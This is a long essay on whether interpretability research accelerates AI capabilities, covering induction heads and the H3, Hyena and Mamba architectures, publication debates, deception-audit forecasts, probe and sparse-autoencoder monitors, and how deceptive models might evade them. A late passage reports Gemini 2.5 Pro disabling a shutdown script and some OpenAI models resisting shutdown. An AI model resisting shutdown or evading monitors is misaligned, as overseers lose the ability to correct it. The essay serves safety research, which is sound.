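Soares's example uses a two-year speedup, but few individual projects could have such a large effect. One commenter pointed out that nearly everything people do affects AI timelines a little, and suspected that other effects often matter more, such as changing the attitudes of those who will develop AI. For this commenter, a key variable was the time between understanding the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The commenter thought each doubling of that interval might be worth around 0.5 to 1% of the future's value, and that keeping the systems people have built close to the limit of what is technically possible could help lengthen it.

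Others questioned the figure and the strategy. One asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people would lengthen the interval, instead of making it start and end earlier by the same amount. Another expected developers to build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, as might happen if an automated evolutionary search produced it. The interval would then be negative, so doubling it would make things worse.

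Under the 50-year distribution used earlier, a paper that brings AGI forward by one week lowers the chance of having 25 years by roughly 0.04 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the value the commenter put on one doubling, so a single paper could easily have more important effects. But a hundred such papers, if their effects add up, come close to Soares's two years, so an individual researcher can reasonably ignore an effect on timelines that the field cannot. The estimate also depends on interpretability affecting timelines at all. One reader doubted this, arguing that only work on scaling (building ever larger models) made much difference.

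Calendar time is useful for more than research. The computer engineer Wei Dai showed this in a reply to Yudkowsky, using a model with no serial steps. Unsafe AI requires 1,000 units of work and gets ten a year, while safe AI requires 2,000 and gets one. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years, when safety researchers have done only 100 units. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years, with about the same amount of safety work done. Unsafe AI comes first in both cases, but the slower world has much more time for something to change the odds, possibly a larger safety community. A commenter on Soares's post made the related point that recruiting students from university groups takes years to produce results.

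### Safety work that has to come late

Byrnes had conceded that some safety work has to wait. He uses "Endgame Safety" to mean all the work left until the last moments before dangerously powerful AGI, or even after it, but denies that the need for such work is a reason to reach the endgame sooner. He argues that if AGI arrives N years early, the effect is basically the same as if every safety researcher hibernated for N years and then went back to work. They would do better to spend those years on the problems they can already study, and the endgame would still come afterward.

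Interpretability researchers may be tempted to hurry because they need models worth interpreting. The commenter who called parts of interpretability serial gave an example from image recognition. People cannot interpret the internal patterns of small networks trained on handwritten digits, but the patterns in larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Other findings may have a similar threshold, and a safety team might want to build a stronger model to cross it. Byrnes would have the team wait for someone else to build the model, or prepare for several possible designs in the meantime. This is good advice as long as the team has useful work to do on existing models. Once that work runs out, the team gains little by waiting, though people working on other strands still benefit from the time.

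Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, made a more careful argument for hurrying. He said that capabilities research now would lengthen the endgame, the period in which alignment research is more effective, by avoiding a computing overhang. An overhang is a stock of hardware so large that a new algorithm could become dangerous almost as soon as someone found it. If people find the algorithm while hardware is still scarce, AI should improve more gradually. Byrnes replied that this depends on guessing which obstacles developers will meet in which order. He thought the world already had far more computing power than AGI would need, so hurrying could bring the endgame forward without lengthening it.

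Another proposal is to pause AI development just before it becomes dangerous, when researchers could experiment on the most advanced systems. In Soares's model, a two-year pause would restore the two years lost to the earlier speedup, and interpretability researchers could spend them on models much closer to the ones that matter. The length of the pause would depend on how far behind the nearest competitor was. Byrnes expected any delay to be harder to achieve at that stage, because by then many powerful groups would see AGI as within reach.

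## Induction heads and the dispute over publishing interpretability work, 2023

Until late 2022, people who worried that interpretability would speed up AI had few concrete examples. Then two papers on new language model architectures credited Anthropic's research on a small mechanism called the induction head. By the following spring, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether to keep publishing interpretability work at all.

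### How an induction head works

Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token, then copies information from the tokens with high weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after this sequence:

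blue 7 red 4 green 9 red

If "red" was followed by "4" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "4" more likely to come next when "red" appears again. The simplest version takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "4" records that it came after "red". In the second layer, the induction head compares the latest "red" with this information, finds the match at "4" and copies that token. The meaning of the tokens doesn't matter, so the head also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

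*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and her colleagues thought this was also true of large models and of patterns looser than exact copying. In a timeline of the field, Wiegreffe (2024) dates their first report to March 2022.

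Later evidence supports them, at least for small models and simple patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting invented token sequences. When the researchers replaced the output of every induction head with zeros, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

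### From a mechanism to two architectures

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead carry forward a fixed-size summary, so their computation grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022 they still predicted text less well than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two invented tasks, citing Olsson's argument that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that came after it the first time. Associative recall resembles the colours and numbers above, with several pairs to remember. The researchers tested models with two layers:

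| Type of model | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the two existing state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed the H3 layer to do both. To learn the pair "red 4", the layer keeps a short record of recent tokens and uses it to store "4" in a longer memory only if the token before it was "red". It then outputs "4" only when the current token is "red" again.

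The improvement carried over to real text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the two older designs scored 24.0 and 24.9, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers had the best score, 19.6. The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, and a hybrid with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

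In February, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) followed with *Hyena Hierarchy*, which introduced a layer called Hyena that used no attention. Several of them had also worked on H3. They made the invented tasks harder, with longer sequences and more possible tokens, and used them to choose between designs. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer using 20% less training computation, though their smaller model saved less than 1%. The layer ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but was no faster on sequences shorter than about 4,000. The different designs ranked in the same order on the invented tasks as on real text. Interpretability had therefore helped supply a cheap test that could rule out a weak architecture before anyone paid to train a large model.

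H3 appeared about nine months after the first report on induction heads, and Hyena about eleven. Their designers only had to know what the heads do. Researchers were still working on the harder question of why training produces them more than three years after that report. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) answered it for a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training can vary the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found experimentally that three of these explain why the induction head appears. This fits the critics' claim that engineers can use a finding long before anyone fully understands it.

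It is less clear how much the induction head research sped anything up. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they based H3 loosely on linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less compute. They might well have found the same weaknesses without Anthropic's work, if somewhat later. According to the Hyena paper's acknowledgements, quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things. But people are generous in acknowledgements, and we can't tell from this one how long the delay would have been.

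The case study, from September 2023, predicted that neither paper would shorten AI timelines much and that this type of architecture probably wouldn't become the state of the art. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, but their descendants were more successful than that prediction suggests. In December 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model that builds on H3, and they also tested it on an induction head task. Companies then combined Mamba layers with attention in commercial language models, including AI21's Jamba in 2024 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in 2025. A later version of Hyena became the basis of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. By 2026 the two papers' main legacy was therefore a type of layer that needs less compute than attention and is used alongside it. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep their architectures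 secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use such layers too.

### The case that the costs come first

Alarm about H3 among safety researchers on Twitter helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in April 2023. They reported that two recent capability papers, evidently H3 and Hyena, had cited the induction head work as a core motivation, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this. They knew of very few other capability gains that would not have happened without interpretability. But they suspected that the field was too far behind the best models to be useful, and that any tool good enough to help with safety would help with capabilities to a similar degree. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a run of harmless publications would be poor evidence that the next one was safe.

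Nate Soares had raised the same problem shortly before, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research and thought the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he predicted that if interpretability ever succeeded enough to matter, researchers would find serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He thought they would have to start working in private before they reached that point.

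Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who contributed his opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, gave a reason to expect this order. He thought that understanding a network helps people align it and strengthen it about equally, much as the same physics leads to reactors and bombs. He also thought that safety would probably require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in ordinary computer code and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He expected such knowledge to bring massive capability gains, because developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork.

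In this argument, the harm comes before the safety benefit because reliable audits require a high level of understanding, not just because AI capabilities improve in proportion to understanding. Suppose we measure understanding from 0 to 100, each point brings critical systems three days closer, and an audit becomes reliable only at 80 points. By the time the audit works, critical systems are 240 days closer. If the field stalls at 70 points, the world has lost 210 days and has no reliable audit. The argument is weaker if a partly reliable audit is worth having.

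Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability to newcomers in AI safety, attributed the difference to measurement. He argued in August 2023 that capability is much easier to optimize than safety because it has clear metrics. An engineer who learns that a network is made of separable modules can try skipping some of them and see at once whether the model runs faster without losing accuracy. Overseers have no comparable score for whether a model is deceiving anyone, and Segerie thought auditing for deception was out of reach. He also mentioned the logit lens, a method that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer. He said its practical use so far was to speed up inference, though the paper he had in mind used a very similar method without citing the logit lens. The engineers may have arrived at the idea independently, in which case interpretability research did not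 speed up their work.

A commenter on the case study argued that others will mostly use a new finding for capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and alignment is harder. Another reader objected that this conclusion doesn't follow. If a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more helps very little, but one workable approach to a hard problem may help enormously. Both could be right about different findings. A slightly more efficient layer has many alternatives, but a method that cut the cost of training tenfold would have few.

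### No track record, and the cost of paralysis

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, wanted people to settle such questions with data. Writing on the EA Forum as Dan H, he said that transparency research had so far not affected general capabilities, which he took as evidence of differential progress in favour of safety. He distrusted common sense about deep learning because so many of the field's results are unintelligible even in hindsight.

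A similar exchange took place in May 2023 under Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, which asked people to stop pushing the frontier but exempted alignment researchers who did so as an unwanted side effect. One reader asked for a single example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that had depended decisively on transparency research, and another offered Hyena. Hyena doesn't meet the first reader's standard, because Poli and colleagues had tested it only on language models with fewer than a billion parameters. It does show what a spillover looks like in its first year, when it is still too small to have a noticeable effect on the leading models.

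The lack of a track record is also evidence against the benefits of interpretability. In the discussion of the case study, the commenter who worried about the number of capabilities researchers said that interpretability had led to as few improvements in alignment as in capabilities. This person could name only one novel method, activation addition, which was an early form of steering. A reader of Soares's interpretability post suspected that the record would change as models grew. Most advances had come from tinkering, the reader argued, but developers have more reason to look for insight first when each experiment costs more.

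Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher who gave Hobbhahn and Chan his opinion, agreed that the field had done little for either safety or capabilities, "mostly because we aren't very good at it". He wanted it to become large and thriving, with many academics, some of whom would inevitably be excited about capabilities, so he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard. In his view, researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding. He thought indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic finding, were too hard to predict and too paralysing to worry about. This is reasonable advice for one researcher choosing a project, but H3 and Hyena arose in this indirect way.

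Commenters also disagreed about what the shortage of safety researchers meant for publishing. One thought it made publishing good, because the few people in interpretability gain a lot from each other's results while the many people in capabilities hardly notice them. The commenter on the case study drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Two participants discussed a bet on whether good machine learning engineers would put anything by Chris Olah among the ten most useful things to read. One thought the odds against it were about four to one. The other believed Olah's work made people better engineers, but wouldn't bet on the top ten at even odds.

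### Six months for tools that everyone uses

In reply to Soares's post on interpretability, a forum user called 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy when they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. Interpretability also produces tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with the software libraries used to build neural networks. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn preferred a world where capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily, and does so, to one where capabilities are six months behind and nobody has such tools.

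Whether this is a good trade depends on when critical systems arrive. The tools are ready in month 60, counting from spring 2023. With the six-month speedup, they are ready in time only if critical systems would otherwise have arrived in month 66 (autumn 2028) or later. If critical systems would have arrived in month 48, the world loses some time (perhaps less than six months, since the spillovers would still be building up) and gets only unfinished tools.

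Let p be the probability that critical systems would otherwise arrive in month 66 or later. Let b be the amount by which finished tools would lower the probability of catastrophe, and c the amount by which losing six months would raise it. If we ignore the value of unfinished tools and charge the full cost whatever the date, the trade is worth taking when

p × b > c

If losing six months adds one percentage point to the risk and the tools remove four, the trade is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. Someone who thinks six months hardly matter should accept the trade even if a late arrival is unlikely. For someone who puts most of their hope in other research that needs every available year, c may be larger than b, and then the trade isn't worthwhile whatever the arrival date.

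The trade might not stay as good as 1a3orn described. Developers would use the tools to improve their models, so the speedup might not stop at six months. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post warned that someone could build an AGI out of well-understood components without understanding the AGI. In that case b would be small even if everyone had the tools.

### Delaying the spillover without delaying the payoff

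The trade also looks better compared with having no interpretability tools at all than it might compared with developing them more cautiously. Several people proposed giving safety researchers the findings first.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested publishing in stages. A team would first send a private document to a few trusted people. It could then post the work on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a public preprint server, and finally submit it to a conference. Work with little potential to advance capabilities could go straight to a wide audience. They thought that basic insights into how networks work needed the most caution, methods such as probing needed less, and another example of a known kind of circuit needed very little.

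Staged publication is meant to delay the spillover without delaying the safety payoff. If Olsson's team had shared its findings only privately for a year, H3 might have come out a year later, provided nobody else had the same idea. But waiting would also have kept the work from people who might have joined the field because of it. One commenter admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful. Nanda replied that it could draw many researchers into useful interpretability work, which he considered a huge benefit. Staged publication is also hardest to apply to basic insights, because other safety researchers need those most.

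Secrecy could also protect interpretability's benefits for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train their models against a published test for deception, producing models that pass it but still deceive people in ways it doesn't cover. They recommended holding some tests in reserve. This reason for secrecy would apply even if interpretability had no effect on capabilities.

Soares wanted a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Bushnaq thought people should start on confidentiality agreements and rules of trust early, because setting them up near the end would take valuable time. A network confined to one AI company would offer less protection. Olah said Anthropic weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult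 cases. Such a review can keep a finding from rivals, but Anthropic would still have it, and Anthropic also builds some of the strongest models.

Both remedies reduce lead time. Published work attracts recruits and criticism, lets strangers build on it, and helps researchers get jobs and funding. How much secrecy delays research depends on the kind of work. Suppose a tool takes a small group three years of conceptual research, whether or not they publish, followed by 100 person-years of testing and improvement. If the work is public, 50 people do the second part in two years, and the tool is ready in month 60. In a closed network, 20 people need five years, and it is ready in month 96.

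Suppose also that open development brings critical systems forward by six months, as in 1a3orn's trade, and closed development by only one. The open tool is ready in time if critical systems would otherwise have arrived in month 66 or later, and the closed tool if they would have arrived in month 97 or later. Openness is therefore clearly better only for arrival dates in between, from about autumn 2028 to spring 2031. For earlier dates, neither tool is ready, and openness makes critical systems arrive five months sooner than secrecy would. For later dates, both tools are ready and openness has the same disadvantage, though it also gives people longer to learn to use the tool. Real tools would improve gradually, so these boundaries would be less sharp, but a person could still favour secrecy because they expect critical AI either very soon or very late.

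Stephen Casper, another researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Shovelain and Mckernon similarly advised researchers to choose safer topics in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). They considered it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, since developers can use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. They also preferred tools that explain models to people over tools that explain models to other AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. Choosing safer topics avoids the drawbacks of secrecy only if research on those topics is enough to produce a reliable audit. Bushnaq doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more than capabilities.

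### If powerful AI is coming anyway

Shovelain and Mckernon made an exception to their caution. They wrote that if people were going to deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what, interpretability would become "more valuable and less dangerous". People would need to know what the system was doing and why, and side effects on capabilities might no longer matter.

The increase in value is easy to accept, but the decrease in danger depends on what is inevitable. If powerful AI is certain to come eventually, a spillover can't create a danger that people would otherwise have avoided permanently, but it can bring that danger forward by, say, six months, leaving less time for other safety work. The spillover is harmless only if the date is fixed too, or if critical systems will arrive before developers can use the finding.

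The commenter on the case study who thought the field was harmful on balance made an exception of this second kind. They expected a solution to superposition to bring many alignment benefits in the short term but to be harmful in the long run, so such a solution looked better the closer AGI was. In the earlier example of the 60-month audit, a nearer AGI date could make the research look worse, because the spillover came long before the audit. The commenter assumed instead that the safety benefits would come first.

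The case of induction heads gives one estimate of how long a spillover takes. The first prototype appeared nine months after the finding, and a descendant reached a commercial language model after about two years, when AI21 released Jamba in March 2024. If critical systems had been due within those two years, the finding would have come too late to speed them up much. It could have made them safer only if researchers had turned it into a working safety tool in that time.

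## Forecasts of the safety payoff and their revision, 2023 to 2025

Researchers who forecast when interpretability would pay off for safety usually expected it to take longer than the roughly two years the induction head finding took to reach a commercial model. Some doubted that interpretability would ever make a reliable audit possible.

### Eight levels of transparency

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie judged that auditing models for deception was out of reach. He relied partly on a ladder of eight levels that AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022).

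Understanding what one attention head does is much easier than showing that no part of a model is deceptive. Showing that is harder still if the model is trying to hide something. By a deceptive model, Hubinger means one that knows something about its training and plays along in order to look aligned. His levels also depend on what researchers can do with their tools:

| What researchers can do | For some parts of a model | For a whole model that isn't deceptive | For a whole model that may be deceptive |
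|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Part of level 7 |
| Understand how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Train on the tools' findings and still trust the tools | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

The bottom row matters because finding a fault doesn't fix it, and training a model against a tool may only teach the model to fool the tool, as Hobbhahn and Chan also warned. Hubinger expected the higher levels to depend on the lower ones, although he thought people would solve parts of them out of order. On this view, much of interpretability research has to be done in sequence, which takes time.

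Segerie placed the field at level 2 and thought it had already met negative results at level 4. He wrote that only levels 7 and 8 offered any way to combat deception. Hubinger was slightly more hopeful, because at level 6 developers could check for something that deception requires. For example, if deception requires planning far ahead, they could train a model that never does so, and they wouldn't have to detect deception itself. Levels 4 and 5 don't offer this option, because developers would have to know already that the model wasn't deceptive before they could trust the results.

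Segerie also repeated Hubinger's warning that a model can be disposed to deceive before it has any thoughts about deception. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, in which case a scan would find nothing.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who commented on Segerie's essay, thought a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed on something like this scale to be useful, but he saw a clearer use for methods that study a model's behaviour at a higher level without explaining every part. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, objected to asking for the uses in advance, arguing that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before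 knowing what it was. This is a good reason to fund some open-ended research, but it doesn't help anyone estimate when the research will pay off.

Segerie reviewed his forecasts in about January 2025. He said that calling auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach" had been a little too strong, and put the chance that he had been right between 30% and 70%. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and simple probes had detected models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on cue. But the first major audits for deception had tested models' behavior without examining their internals. He suggested the weaker claim that auditing for deception was currently much simpler without interpretability.

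He also withdrew much of his warning about spillovers. He thought sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't boost capabilities much even if they became useful, though he wouldn't be surprised if interpretability led to a new kind of AI that learned from far less data. One of the field's sharpest critics had become more hopeful about its benefits and less worried about its risks. These were informal judgements on his own record, but they went against his earlier public position.

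Dmitry Vaintrob, replying to Segerie in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, was most sympathetic to the objection about time. He thought AGI would very likely arrive before researchers had even messy ways of tracking deception inside a model. But he could imagine a tool that checks every token for deception using little compute, without explaining the whole network. This could work if only a couple of high-level behaviours are active for any one token and deception is one of them. He gave none of his hopeful scenarios better than even odds.

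### Amodei's two dates

Amodei was much more optimistic about the science. In April 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability providing a reliable scanner for problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the scanner would arrive three to nine years after those systems. But he gave 2026 or 2027 as an early date for them, not necessarily the most likely one, so the gap he expected may have been smaller.

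He described this as a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is less ambitious than the full scanner. A check that finds 19 out of 20 kinds of problem would meet this goal even if it missed deception.

Amodei's confidence came largely from recent progress. By April 2025, researchers could trace a model's reasoning through its circuits and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. One year of rapid progress is weak evidence about the next five years, particularly when the remaining steps include finding problems that a model is trying to hide.

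The first of his three proposals for improving the odds was to put more people on the problem, at other AI companies as well as in universities. He thought the latest results on circuits had opened many directions that researchers could follow in parallel. If he was right, more researchers would shorten the wait, and interpretability in 2025 needed less serial time than its defenders had often claimed.

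The second was for governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that the companies could learn from each other. He opposed requiring the scans themselves because the practice was too new for anyone to know what a law should require.

The third was to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Amodei believed that well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to mature. Without such a lead, he thought, rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible. But the smallest gap between his dates is three years, so even a two-year pause would be enough only if interpretability also advanced faster than he expected or powerful AI arrived later than in his early scenario.

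Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire gave an earlier date, predicting in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. Goodfire also wrote in *On optimism for interpretability* that it believes the tools can be ready before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Both forecasts come from a company whose business depends on the research succeeding.

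### Whether an audit can be reliable at all

Neel Nanda, who by then led a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disputed the goal itself in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), written partly in response to Amodei. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He now thought people were applying a double standard by dwelling on the flaws of tests based only on a model's behaviour and overlooking equally serious flaws in tests of its internals.

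Nanda expected that interpretability tools would keep missing things. A model seems to have some clean structure that researchers can explain and a long tail of messy rules and special cases that they can't. Even if deception is in the clean part, as he guessed, failing to find it doesn't prove it is absent. Researchers also have no correct answer to compare their explanations with, so they can't easily tell how much they have understood. And a capable model might learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools can't read them.

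A reader suggested that the unexplained part of a model might not be a problem, because researchers who understood 99.9% of the model could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another participant replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50% of the small pieces they were meant to explain. A further objection was that even with 99.9% understood, many rules that make sense separately might do something unexpected together.

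Nanda wanted developers to keep using interpretability as part of a combination of imperfect safeguards, including some that check what the model writes and some that check its activations. If a check of a model's written reasoning misses 10% of deceptive models and a probe of its activations misses 30%, only 3% get past both, provided the misses are unrelated. But if the probe misses every model that the other check misses, adding it catches no more deceptive models. Three checks that each miss 10%, with unrelated misses, would together catch 99.9%, which was Nanda's tentative standard for high reliability. Developers can't count on the misses being unrelated, though, because a model clever enough to evade one check on purpose may evade the others too.

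Lucius Bushnaq had argued that spillovers would come first because a reliable audit requires so much understanding. If reliable audits are unattainable, his argument is a reason not to wait for them while the spillovers add up. But if an unreliable probe is useful as soon as it catches something that the other safeguards miss, interpretability can start improving safety much earlier than he assumed.

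Nanda stressed that he wasn't very confident. He felt unable to predict the effect of large numbers of AGI systems doing interpretability research, which he thought might well happen before superintelligence.

### A test for sparse autoencoders

By 2025, many researchers had spent years on one step in the sequence, overcoming superposition. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had described this as the challenge Olah's team was working on so that other exciting work could follow. Sparse autoencoders seemed to be the solution, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them. The team then asked whether they were better than simpler tools at a task that mattered in its own right.

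Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in early 2025. The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to detect when a user asks for help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

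The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

The ordinary probe clearly outperformed the probes built on autoencoder features. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

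To see whether the autoencoder was losing information, the team also trained ordinary probes on the vectors the autoencoder had reconstructed. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original vectors. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the difference to 0.039. On new prompts of the familiar kind, the difference was only about 0.002. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that helps a probe handle unfamiliar prompts, as a safety monitor must.

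Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before comparing the probes, which helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect flaws in data about as well as autoencoders could. Two of them had also worked on the DeepMind study, so the results aren't fully independent. Anthropic researchers found autoencoders slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

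Detecting harmful intent suits an ordinary probe because researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples, which they can't do for a hidden goal they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues still considered sparse autoencoders promising for exploring such unexplained behaviour, but they made improving them a lower research priority.

The result was a setback for the steps meant to lead to a full audit, but it was encouraging for anyone who needed a monitor soon. Linear probes take little compute and are older than sparse autoencoders, and the team thought developers could already use them in many ways to watch for unsafe behaviour.

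*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later acknowledged that for the first six months after Anthropic's initial results with sparse autoencoders, the DeepMind team had learned little about whether the autoencoders would deliver what the team hoped. It had been measuring how accurately they reconstructed a vector for a given number of active features, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. A field can lose serial time this way, because an early start saves less time if researchers can't tell whether a step has worked.

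### The pragmatic turn

The same essay announced in December 2025 that the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now starts with something that would help AGI go well, such as finding hidden goals in powerful systems, and then chooses a "proxy task" on current models to measure progress. For hidden goals, one group of researchers could train a goal into a model and another could try to discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to learn within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising.

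Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and change its instructions, without looking inside the model. In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. After reading its written reasoning, the researchers suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even when given that instruction, so confusion doesn't explain the behaviour of every model.

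The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that pays off in two to five years, because it thinks AGI might come that soon and that the first dangerous systems would then resemble current ones. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long projects go faster when researchers can check each step. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's work on a Claude model as an example, because simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

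In the discussion of the essay, Ngo objected to the ten-year limit. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of theories they had not yet invented, and being allowed to consider only plans that would work within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk from AI. The DeepMind team accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected research. The team wanted some researchers to continue this work but thought too many already preferred it.

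The team was changing the direction of a small field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability. Moving even ten people from one approach to the other could therefore change how soon either produces results.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself, not his team. He compared partial methods to fixing software by printing a few values at a time instead of using a proper debugger, which would show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expected AGI to look very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and he thought many pragmatic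 methods were certain to fail at some point.

Gao argued that ambitious interpretability research does get feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. On the strictest measures he knew of, every existing method scored zero. He took this as a sign that the field has demanding measures to improve on, though it also shows how much the methods still need to improve.

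Gao's main evidence of progress was that circuits had become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. In late 2025, his team at OpenAI could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly conceded, because his team had trained models that were easier to explain. Most of the weights in these models are zero, so each part has few connections to others.

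OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes one such circuit. The model has to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit records the kind of opening mark, skips the tokens in between to retrieve it, and copies it to the end. The circuit still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

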